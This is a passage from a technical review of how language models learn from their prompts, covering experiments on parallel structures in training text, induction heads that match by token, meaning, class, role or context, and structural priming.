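The difficulty is to find such pairs without first listing every possible template. Chen, Zhao and colleagues reasoned that if two phrases follow the same template, learning one should help with the other. Their test takes a trained copy of the smallest GPT-2 and has three steps:

1. Measure the probability that the model gives to the last token of the later phrase, here "2013", after the words before it.
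2. Train the model for a single step on the earlier phrase, so that "2015" becomes more likely after its own context.
3. Measure the probability of "2013" again.

The strength of the parallel structure is

strength = log P(last token of later phrase | its context, after the step) − log P(the same, before the step)

If the probability of "2013" rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the strength is log(1.2), or about 0.18. Testing every pair separately would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. In a sample, the results correlated at 0.71 with those from separate tests.

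They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained the same models on unaltered text and on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions. The few-shot tests covered nine tasks, including changing a verb's tense, turning adjectives into nouns and copying a phrase, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt.

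Disrupting parallel structures reduced few-shot accuracy by 51 per cent on average, while the random replacements reduced it by about 2 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy was above chance. The last column gives results for text in which the researchers disrupted other tokens that depend on distant context but are not part of a parallel structure.

| GPT-2 model | Unaltered text | Parallel structures disrupted | Other long-range dependencies disrupted |
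|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.3 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Medium | 34.8 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Large | 38.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| XL | 38.7 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

The damage was specific to learning from the prompt. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task instead of putting examples in the prompt, the models trained on disrupted parallel structures did about as well as those trained on random replacements.

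Literal repetition could not explain the whole effect. In another version of the experiment, the researchers left intact any pair of phrases ending in the same two tokens, the [A][B] … [A][B] pattern that an induction head completes, and few-shot accuracy still fell by 38 per cent. Şahin and colleagues left repeated pairs out of the loss, and their model learned abstractive tasks with little training in copying. Both experiments suggest that few-shot learning draws on regularities in text beyond exact repeats.

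Even accuracy on the copying task fell by 82 per cent in the version that left literal repeats in place. The models may still have had induction heads, because the task requires more than repeating a passage. To copy a new phrase in a few-shot prompt, a model must first work out that the answer starts with the first word of that phrase, whereas ordinary induction would promote the words that began the earlier answers.

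### How much of this is syntax?

Some parallel structures are syntactic. In one example from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, "we will estimate" and "it can be" both consist of a subject, a modal verb and a main verb. A category-matching head could treat "can" as a repeat of "will", attend to "estimate" and make verbs more likely, whereas copying "estimate" would give the wrong word.

Many other pairs are not syntactic, such as synonyms, dates after a line break, places in the same region, and basketball players with their positions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues do not report how common each type was or disrupt one type at a time, so the fall of 51 per cent cannot show how much syntactic templates contribute. Modal verbs also come before main verbs throughout English, so a model can predict a verb after "can" from its weights, without using an earlier phrase.

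The experiment did not examine attention heads either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues conjecture that induction heads might help predict parallel structures, but leave the question to future work. Their test for parallel structures cannot answer it because the test changes the model's weights. It shows that learning one phrase helps the model with another, but doesn't show whether the model would attend to the first phrase when reading the second.

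All four models had already learned to use their prompts before the experiment began. The random endings then trained them not to rely on a familiar template to predict what came next. The result is good evidence that training text can remove few-shot learning from a model, but weaker evidence about how the ability first develops. Training from scratch on text without parallel structures would be a better test, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues name it as a next step. No direct replication of their experiment seems to have appeared.

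*From Copying to Composition* (2026) suggests that training on text with relevant structure may not be enough to change how a model uses its prompt. On the researchers' test, SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, tended to copy the closest ending in the prompt. Training it on a billion more tokens of text, including passages that define a term and later use it, did not change this. When synthetic practice made up 3 per cent of the training text, the model's preference for copying had reversed by the first checkpoint. In a smaller version of the model, penalising ten heads that favoured the copied answer stopped them attending to it but did not make the model produce the right one.

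A data experiment on category matching would have to isolate pairs like "will estimate" and "can be", which share a grammatical template but no words and little meaning. Researchers could disrupt only those pairs in the training text, train a model from scratch, and score its heads separately for exact and category matching. Templates unusual in English would be the most informative.

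## Heads that match meaning, pattern or role

The experiments on training text show which regularities help a model learn from its prompt, but not which heads use them. To find out what kind of match a head responds to, researchers examine heads individually. They observe where a head attends and which tokens its output promotes. They also intervene, either by removing the head or by patching it, which means replacing its output on one prompt with its output on another. Intervention usually gives stronger evidence, since a head can attend to the right word without affecting the prediction.

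### Words with the same meaning

Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that passed the test on repeated random tokens and also did something more abstract. They presented three examples, which they called anecdotal, from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template | 0.69 | 0.94 |

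The model processed the same sentence in English, French and German. During the French version, the translation head attended at each point to the English word whose translation should come next. Word order differs between the languages, so the head had to jump around the English sentence instead of always attending a fixed number of tokens back.

The translation head's direct contributions to the logits favoured the correct translation overall, but the head often attended to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output first, which would fit its low copying score. They did not remove or patch the head, so they could not show how much the model's translations depended on it.

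Feucht and colleagues did intervene, on heads that copy whole words. They called these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads, which copy one token at a time. The difficulty is that both kinds help to copy an ordinary word. The researchers separated them by using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model might read as "w", "ax" and "wing". The method has three steps:

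1. Run the model on some random tokens and "waxwing", followed by the same random tokens and "w". Record each head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w".
2. Replace everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that the model can no longer find "waxwing" there.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt, but insert one head's recorded output at the same position as before.

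The concept copying score is the resulting change in the probability of "ax", averaged over 1,024 names and other terms:

score = P("ax" | altered prompt, head's output replaced) − P("ax" | altered prompt)

The model predicts "ax" one position after the patched one. A head that carried only the next token would help the model predict "w" but not "ax", so a high score suggests that the head carries more of the word. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the first token.

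In four models with about seven or eight billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The concept heads also did more than carry several tokens at a time. When the researchers measured how much each head helped with the second of several random tokens, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

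Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head by mean ablation. The prompts contained ten words and then a parallel list, such as their English translations. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | accuracy fell | little effect |
| Copying random tokens | little effect | copying failed |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |

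The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it could copy them by meaning or token by token. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2-7b paraphrased it, for example changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two kinds of head was weaker for single-token words, and removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia.

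To test what information concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of them from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they did the same with function vector heads, the model kept the word but changed the language. The division between the two kinds of head is not complete, because in both Llama models the same head ranked first for concept copying and for function vectors.

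This is strong causal evidence that heads can copy something more abstract than a token, but weaker evidence that they can match on something abstract. In the scoring prompts, the random tokens before "waxwing" are identical both times, so a head could find its place by exact matching and then copy the meaning. Exact matching is not enough for the translation lists, but Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the heads find the right word there. Syntactic category alone would not be enough either, because in a list of ten nouns, knowing that the next word is a noun does not help to choose one.

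Heads that match by meaning may also work over shorter distances than heads that match by token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, placed an item in a long document along with three decoys of the same format. When the question named the item, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten, even at a distance of 32,000 tokens. When the question described the item without sharing any of its content words, the model did at least as well at about a thousand tokens but almost always failed at 32,000.

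### Words of the same kind

Olsson and colleagues' template head matched classes of words rather than individual meanings. They wrote lines of two words and a label, using four templates:

- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

After "January bird:", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though the word "bird" appears in both the prompt and that line. Over a range of similar problems, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions.

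To put 65 per cent of its attention on the correct labels, the head must have used semantic classes, not just parts of speech, at least some of the time. If the four templates are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over the labels would put 25 per cent on the correct ones. A head that distinguished only nouns from adjectives might tell months from colours but could not tell animals from fruit, so it would reach about 50 per cent.

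The head also depended on earlier layers. It attended from a colon, which is the same in every line, so those layers must already have brought information about the two words to that position. As with the translation head, the evidence is the head's attention and its direct contributions to the logits.

A later method makes it possible to see which properties determine a head's attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke the vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, into features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that researchers extract with a second trained network and label according to the text that activates it. If the vector at position *i* is roughly a sum of features *f* with strengths *a*, and the vector at position *j* a sum of features *g* with strengths *b*, the attention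 score becomes

*s*(*i*, *j*) ≈ Σ *a*(*f*) · *b*(*g*) · (*f* · *Q* · *g*ᵀ),  summed over all pairs of features

where *Q* is again the query-key matrix. Each term measures how much one pair of features adds to the score.

One prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended in "Aunt", which Haiku completed with "Sally". The heads responsible attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle, although the result looks like exact matching on "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from these heads' attention scores, Haiku predicted other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads at once, probably because other heads would otherwise have compensated.

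The first step of the circuit also used classes. The heads that moved information about "Aunt" to "Sally" did so mostly because they attend from first names to titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr", whereas a textbook previous-token head would need only the position.

When the prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended in "Aunt Mary", two terms led the heads to attend to "Sue". One matched "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and the other matched the aunt-or-uncle features at both positions. This resembles the idealised head with the category bonus. A real model can evidently combine an exact match and a class match in one score, though the class here is semantic.

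In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explored the same model's heads on ordinary text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. The loose matches included translations, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. One head matched rhymes. At "gleam" in a poem, it attended to the line break after "dream", because both words end a line and contain the same vowel sound. It then promoted another line break, copying the token it had attended to as a literal induction head would.

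The rhyme head shows that an induction head can generalise along almost any property that earlier layers have written into the vectors, even one unrelated to meaning. None of the heads Luger and colleagues describe matches by part of speech, but they present case studies, not a full inventory. They base their account of the rhyme head on attention and the breakdown into features, and do not test it with interventions.

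Another of their heads attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a", and the later head seemed to be attending to a mismatch between the countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also tested the head on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. A head can therefore use class membership to attend to non-members, and it may be impossible to tell from the tokens alone what it is comparing.

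### Words in a grammatical relation

Some heads that researchers have called syntactic do something other than match categories. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B to find out whether a head that attends to one word promotes a related word. They called heads that do this semantic induction heads. For example, if a text contains "a nice pen" and a head later attends to "pen", it might promote "nice".

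They considered three grammatical relations: between a verb and its subject, between a verb and its object, and between a modifier and the word it modifies. A standard program identified the relations in 1,000 summaries of scientific papers. To score a head, the researchers converted its output into a probability *p* for each earlier token in the text and kept only the amount by which each exceeded the average:

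*q*(token) = max(0, *p*(token) − average *p*)

relation index = *q*(related word) / Σ *q*(token),  summed over all earlier tokens

Suppose "pen" exceeds the average by 0.05, "nice" by 0.03 and one other word by 0.02. Then the index for "nice" is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. For subjects and objects, some heads had an average index close to 0.3, and for modifiers the highest values were a little lower. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text, no head reached 0.1.

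That baseline is rather weak. Grammatically related words tend to be close together and associated in meaning, so a head that promoted the neighbours of "pen", or words to do with writing, would also beat the baseline. A stricter comparison would use nearby words that have no grammatical relation to "pen".

Even if the heads do encode grammatical relations, they link words that play different parts in a sentence, such as the noun "pen" and the adjective "nice". Category matching would instead pair "pen" with another noun, such as "kettle". The relation index also doesn't require the current token to match anything earlier in the text, so these heads need not perform induction in the usual sense.

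*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes "local syntactic heads" that likewise follow a relation. In "Donna has apple", one such head attends from the object, "apple", to the subject, "Donna". Both words are nouns, but the head follows their relation within the sentence, so attention from one noun to another doesn't by itself show that a head matches categories.

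Ren and colleagues connected their heads to few-shot learning by training another model and saving it every 200 steps. The model began to choose correct labels in pattern tasks after about 1,000 to 2,000 steps, or roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens. The relation index began to rise in the same period for some heads, but had been rising from the start for others. Ren and colleagues infer that the heads play a crucial role in few-shot learning. But they did not remove any heads to test this, and as with the phase change, many other things could have developed at the same time.

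### Items with the same role

Yang and colleagues found heads in Llama3-70B that match items by their role in a pattern, whatever the tokens are. Their evidence comes from intervention as well as attention. Take this prompt, in which every example follows the rule ABA:

seven of seven / doctor blue doctor / lamp green

The correct continuation is "lamp". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

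1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* attend from the second "seven" to the first. Instead of copying the word, they mostly copy its place in the example. The vector at the second "seven" now marks it as a repeat of the first item, which gives it the role A. The same happens at the second "doctor".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the last items of the two complete examples. They retrieve the role A, which is the role that should come next.
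3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* look for the item with the role A in the unfinished example. They attend to "lamp" and raise its logit.

In the second stage, attention alone could not rule out ordinary induction. The researchers' prompts had a separator between items, so a head that matches exact tokens could attend to the same places, as it would at the colons of a few-shot prompt. It would then promote "seven" and "doctor", which are both wrong.

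To show that the heads carry roles, Yang and colleagues used a second prompt that follows the rule ABB:

of seven seven / blue doctor doctor / green lamp

The complete examples end in the same tokens as before, "seven" and "doctor", but these now have the role B. The researchers took a head's output from the second prompt and inserted it into the first. If the head carries only the identity of the token, the answer should stay the same. If it carries the role, the model should move from "lamp" towards "green", the second item in the first prompt's unfinished example. The score is

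score = [logit("green") − logit("lamp")] after patching − [logit("green") − logit("lamp")] before patching

For instance, if the logits of "green" and "lamp" are 8 and 12 before the patch, and 11 and 10 after it, the score is (11 − 10) − (8 − 12) = 5. The researchers found the symbol abstraction heads by patching at the ends of the complete examples, and the symbolic induction heads by patching at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped only "lamp" and "green".

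Each kind of head was also necessary for the task. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same drop.

Symbolic induction heads are largely separate from standard induction heads. Across all heads in the model, the correlation between the symbolic induction score and the prefix-matching score was only 0.13. The correlation with the function vector score was 0.82, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. However, they calculated the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks, so both scores measure how much a head's output matters for the same answers, which makes the high correlation less surprising.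 Using function vector scores from other tasks, such as translation, would have been a stronger test.

The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the roles were the same, but they were also somewhat more similar when the tokens were the same, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

This is the clearest case of induction over something other than tokens. Its second stage has the form that category matching would need, but its first stage relies on a repeated token, so category matching would need a different first stage.

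The follow-up *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* studied when models learn to work out roles from the prompt, by training small transformers only on patterns such as ABA. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but then applied the rule differently, by gradually transforming the vector at the last position, so the three stages aren't the only solution.

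The researchers also varied how many tokens had a fixed role, always appearing as A or always as B. They then swapped the internal representation of the role and counted how often the model gave the answer for the other rule. The answer switched 98 per cent of the time when no token had a fixed role, and almost never when every token had one. Inferring a token's role from the prompt is largely unnecessary if the model can learn that role during training.

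Many English words are close to the second case. If the comparison holds, training on English does little to teach a model to infer a new word's category from the prompt, although a head could still match the categories stored in its weights. Vocabulary size also matters. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained on fixed roles with 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies still answered correctly.

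### Tokens in the same context

Some induction heads require more than an identical token. They also choose between its earlier occurrences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tests this with random tokens arranged in fixed chunks, such as

*a b c*,  *b c a*,  *c b a*

The chunks recur in random order. In the second chunk *a* follows *c*, but in the third *b* does, so a head at *c* must identify the current chunk before it can copy the right token.

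The researchers identified induction heads with the standard test, then checked where those heads attended in the new sequences. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some heads in later layers, but not in earlier ones, learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the token that had followed *c* in the right kind of chunk. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. This task, unlike the symbolic one, therefore depends heavily on heads that pass the test for exact copying.

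The heads behaved similarly in a short English text about visits to San Antonio and San Francisco. The last sentence mentioned the Alamo, which is in San Antonio, and ended with "San". A late head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one divided its attention about equally. The pattern held across 32 such prompts, but this part of the evidence comes only from measuring attention.

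Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that heads in the same layer can also prefer different occurrences of a repeated phrase. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that induction heads in Llama-2-7b can also attend strongly to a repeated item in one context but not in a control.

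Oskin looked for such behaviour in ordinary prose by recording where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model processed four novels. Positions after a two-token match received 3.8 times the usual attention for their distance, compared with 1.7 times after a one-token match. Longer matches therefore drew more attention, as in the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed.

For sixteen of the heads, attention to earlier occurrences of the current token was especially useful for predicting the model's next word. These heads did not always attend to the occurrence preceded by the longest run of matching words. When they correctly attended to a different one, the word just before it usually didn't match the word before the current token, but the occurrence tended to come from the same scene or concern the same person. At "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to "the"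 in "to tell the coach", in a scene about a carriage.

"Pay" and "tell" are both verbs, so a head comparing the categories of the preceding words might have picked the same place. Oskin attributes the choice to the shared scene instead. This single example fits both explanations, and Oskin did not remove any heads.

### Parts of speech

No study published by December 2026 appears to have directly tested whether attention heads match words by part of speech. The closest evidence comes from experiments designed to test other things.

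Oskin compared the sixteen heads with rules that use only the text. Each rule picked an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicted that the word after it would follow again. One rule chose the occurrence with the longest run of identical words before it. Another sorted words into 256 classes and chose the longest run of matching classes. Oskin measured how much each rule improved a simple forecast of the model's top prediction:

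| How the earlier occurrence was chosen | Gain in agreement with the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Where the sixteen heads attended | 1.56 to 1.60 |
| Longest match of words or of word classes, and two other rules | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 to 0.74 |

The four rules in the middle row differed by at most about a tenth of a point. Matching by class explained the model's predictions about as well as matching by identical words, and neither explained what the heads added. This is mild evidence against the idea that these heads compare the categories of the preceding words. It is weak evidence about category matching in general, because the current token still had to be identical to an earlier one, so a determiner could never match a different determiner. The 256 classes also may not correspond to parts of speech.

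Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that do use part of speech. They gave Haiku a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), which it completed with "grand" ("large"). The heads responded partly to "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and partly to "adjective" features at the word they attended to. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model more likely to answer with "petit" or a synonym, and suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This is causal evidence that grammatical category can influence attention. But the heads attended to an adjective whose meaning the model had to reverse, not to an earlier word in the same category as the current one.

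Grammatical form may also be more closely tied to token heads than to concept heads. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of each kind of head in Llama-2-7b to pick out part of the model's internal vectors. In the part picked out with concept heads, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave "Beijing". This kind of arithmetic worked 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the unaltered vectors. In the part picked out with token heads, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing". An ending such as *-ing* is a clue to a word's category, so a search for category matching should include token heads as well as the more abstract ones. The arithmetic shows what information the heads can read, but it does not show whether they use that information to find a match.

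A direct test could use Yang and colleagues' method of giving the same token two roles. The prompt would put one invented label after nouns and another after verbs, as in "the puddle zo, they arrive ka, an idea zo, we forget ka", and then end in either "a permit" or "they permit". The last token is the same in both cases, so exact matching could not distinguish them. The nouns would have unrelated meanings, as would the verbs, so semantic classes would not help either. A category-matching head would attend from "permit" to the earlier "zo" in the first case and to "ka" in the second.

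The researchers would also have to vary the words before the nouns and verbs, since a head could otherwise succeed by matching determiners or pronouns. Patching the head's output from one version into the other should then switch the model's answer. If it did, they would next test whether the same head matched nouns and verbs in ordinary prose, where there are no labels and the model can already predict much of what comes next.

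## Whether models use grammatical category learned from context

Researchers can test some predictions of category matching without looking inside a model. After reading "I saw a blick", a model that matches by category should treat "blick" as a noun. It should also be able to reuse the pattern of one sentence in another that shares none of its words. Researchers have tested both predictions, but mostly without examining attention heads.

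### Telling nouns from adjectives by position

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested the first prediction on BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They took snapshots from three training runs and trained a probe on each snapshot to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary text. They then applied the probe to sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]".

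| Test set | Example | Clues to a word's category |
|---|---|---|
| Common or rare words | The dog is happy | position and memory agree |
| Switched words | The happy is dog | position and memory conflict |
| Random vectors | The ___ is ___ | position only |

In the last set, random vectors replaced the embeddings of both words, so the weights held no information about them. Anand and colleagues call success on such a test structural in-context learning, because the model has to rely on the sentence's structure.

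Accuracy on random vectors rose early in training, most clearly in the middle layers, and then fell to chance. On switched sentences, the probe increasingly classified words by their usual category instead of their position, which is reasonable for an ungrammatical sentence like "The happy is dog". The failure on random vectors is stronger evidence against the model using category learned from context, though the probe may be partly responsible, since it was trained on familiar words and might misread unfamiliar vectors.

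A smaller experiment avoided this problem by testing the model's own answers. Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer masked model (one that fills in hidden words, like BERT) on strings such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by one of the two content words as a query. The correct answer was "happy dog dog" for the query "dog" and "happy happy happy" for the query "happy", so the model had to classify the query. A tenth of the words could fill either slot, which meant that a model that only memorised categories could get at most 95 per cent right. When there were no ambiguous words, the model never learned to use position.

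Accuracy on random vectors again rose and then collapsed, even when half the words were ambiguous. With most training distributions, the models still used position to some extent for words they knew, but they lost the ability to do so for unfamiliar vectors. During training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives had formed separate clusters, and random vectors lay far from both. Accuracy collapsed just as a probe became able to tell the two clusters apart.

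### Preserving the ability by forgetting

Anand and colleagues prevented the collapse with active forgetting, an existing method that resets all the embeddings at regular intervals, in this case every 1,000 steps. The resets stop the model from relying on what it has stored about a word. The model became almost perfect on unseen vectors but no longer memorised anything about familiar words.

In temporary forgetting, the resets stop after a set number of steps. The model then memorised common words and still used position for rare and unseen ones. Penalising large weights, which other researchers had used to preserve in-context learning, did not maintain the ability for unseen vectors.

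A transformer can therefore both use categories stored in its weights and infer the categories of unseen words from context, but ordinary training does little to preserve the second ability. This fits the earlier argument that inferring categories from context becomes less useful once the weights store them.

### From masked models to left-to-right models

These results may not apply to models that predict the next word. When BERT processes the second word of "The dog is happy", it can also use "is happy" as context. A left-to-right model has only "The" as context, which an adjective could also follow. Anand and colleagues chose masked models for this reason. The choice makes the test easier to pass, but the induction hypothesis concerns left-to-right models.

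They also ran two experiments on left-to-right models, neither of which tests syntactic category. In the first, based on Chan and colleagues' look-up task, a small model had to label a token that had already appeared with its label. Performance faded on random tokens but lasted on familiar ones. The task requires only exact matching, so the loss is not specific to categories. Even matching identical vectors becomes unreliable when they are unlike any the model has learned.

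The second used snapshots of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and a syllogism:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ___

The score compared the probability of Z with that of Y. When X was an unseen token, accuracy peaked early and later fell below chance, although it became nearly perfect with ordinary letters. A score below chance means that the model preferred Y, which an exact-matching head could cause because Y followed "X are" the first time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Pythia lost an abstract ability or was copying the wrong word. The snapshots were also 5,000 steps apart, too far to relate the peak to the formation of Pythia's induction heads at around step 1,000.

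Brief further training can fix the model's poor performance on unseen tokens. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after each step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy with ordinary letters stayed at about 92 to 93 per cent. Since the embeddings did not change, the improvement must have come from changes to the rest of the network.

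If left-to-right models also lose the ability to infer a category from position alone, category matching could work only with categories the model already knows or can recognise from familiar material, which are the cases where it would add least. But few new words are as unfamiliar to a model as a random vector. A model would normally split "blick" into pieces it has often seen in training, so the results apply most directly to tokens that hardly occurred in the training text.

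### Reusing a sentence structure

People tend to reuse the structure of a sentence they have just heard, which psychologists call structural priming. After hearing "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker", a speaker is more likely to use a prepositional object ("The guest threw the pot to the lady") than a double object ("The guest threw the lady the pot").

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested this on about 1.3 million pairs of sentences. They compared the probability of a target sentence after two primes with the same meaning but different structures:

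priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

If the target's probability is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first prime and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the second, the effect is log(1.2), or about 0.18.

In the main set, the prime and target shared no nouns or verbs and had no closely associated ones. For sentences with prepositional or double objects, they shared no words at all, so if one sentence used "for", the other used "to". The table shows how often GPT-2 Large gave the target a higher probability after the prime with the same structure, where chance would be 50 per cent.

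| Structure of the target | Higher after the matching prime |
|---|---|
| Active | 60.5% |
| Passive | 81.0% |
| Prepositional object | 65.4% |
| Double object | 72.1% |

The passive figure is the highest but also the hardest to interpret. The word "by" appeared in both the passive prime and the passive target, so a tendency to repeat recent words would raise the figure. The two figures for objects are cleaner evidence of something more abstract than word repetition.

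Sinclair and colleagues tested eleven left-to-right models, and only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL showed priming for all four structures. Three masked models, including BERT, favoured one structure regardless of the prime, which is another reason not to generalise from masked models to left-to-right ones.

The priming effect in GPT-2 Large was stronger with more primes and weaker when other sentences came between the prime and the target. Lengthening a noun phrase, for example from "the tea" to "the awful tea from Spain", weakened the effect in several cases but did not eliminate it, so the model was not just repeating a fixed sequence of parts of speech. With nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", priming disappeared for active sentences and prepositional objects, although people still show priming after such sentences.

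Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, extended the work to larger models, including the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Only 26 to 38 per cent of the items showed priming in both directions, and a strong effect for one structure usually went with a weak or negative effect for the other. This opposition comes partly from the measure. The two targets begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the", so anything that makes these words more likely after one prime raises the measured effect for that prime's structure and lowers it for the other. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the targets diverge, the correlation between the two effects in one model weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

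Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven models write their own endings to openings such as "The student sent the". All seven used each structure more often after a matching prime than after an unrelated sentence or no prime. About 70 per cent of the primed endings made the sentence longer than the prime, which Pucci and colleagues take as evidence that the models were not just repeating its parts of speech. But a longer sentence can still contain the same short sequence at the point where the structures diverge, so local category matching remains possible. The models could also copy "to" from the prime, which could account for some of the prepositional objects.

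### Three explanations for priming

Exact matching explains much of the extra priming that shared words produce. Jumelet and colleagues found that a shared preposition was one of the strongest predictors of priming in models, though it makes little difference in people. Only the prepositional prime contains "to", so copying recent words favours the prepositional target. Copying can't explain priming when the prime contains "for" and the target contains "to", because it would promote "for".

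Category matching could explain priming without shared words. Consider two primes and a target:

- Prepositional prime: A pilot bought a pie for an attorney.
- Double-object prime: A pilot bought an attorney a pie.
- Target: The professor sent the tea to the band.

The three words ending in "tea" are a verb, a determiner and a noun. The same sequence appears in the first prime as "bought a pie", followed by "for", and in the second as "bought an attorney", followed by "a". A head that matched these categories would attend to the preposition "for" after the first prime and the determiner "a" after the second. To make "to" more likely after the first prime, the head would also have to make prepositions in general more likely, not only "for".

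Jumelet and colleagues' word-by-word results fit this account. When the prime and target shared no words, the most consistent priming came at the preposition or determiner that begins the second object. They found no similarly balanced effect at the word just before it, which is "tea" in one structure and "band" in the other. Both words are nouns, so syntactic category cannot distinguish them. However, this is only mild support for category matching, because any mechanism that tracks sentence structure should have an effect where the structures diverge.

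The third explanation is error-driven learning, in which a model adjusts its expectations in proportion to how wrong they were. A surprising prime should then have a larger effect, as it does in people. Jumelet and colleagues found this in language models too. Priming was stronger when the prime as a whole was less probable, and when its verb usually takes the other structure. Category matching does not obviously explain either effect. But Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that models could also have learned this pattern by imitating human text, without any internal error correction.

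The table shows which findings each mechanism would explain on its own.

| Finding | Exact matching | Category matching | Error-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming without shared words | no | yes | yes |
| More priming with a shared preposition | yes | no | no |
| More priming after a surprising prime | no | no | yes |
| Less priming after a nonsensical prime | no | no | no |

Error-driven learning seems to predict the opposite of the last finding, because nonsensical primes are surprising. Perhaps the models represent the structure of nonsense sentences less well. In any case, priming probably involves a combination of mechanisms. Jumelet and colleagues' statistical model, which included shared words, surprise and verb preferences, explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

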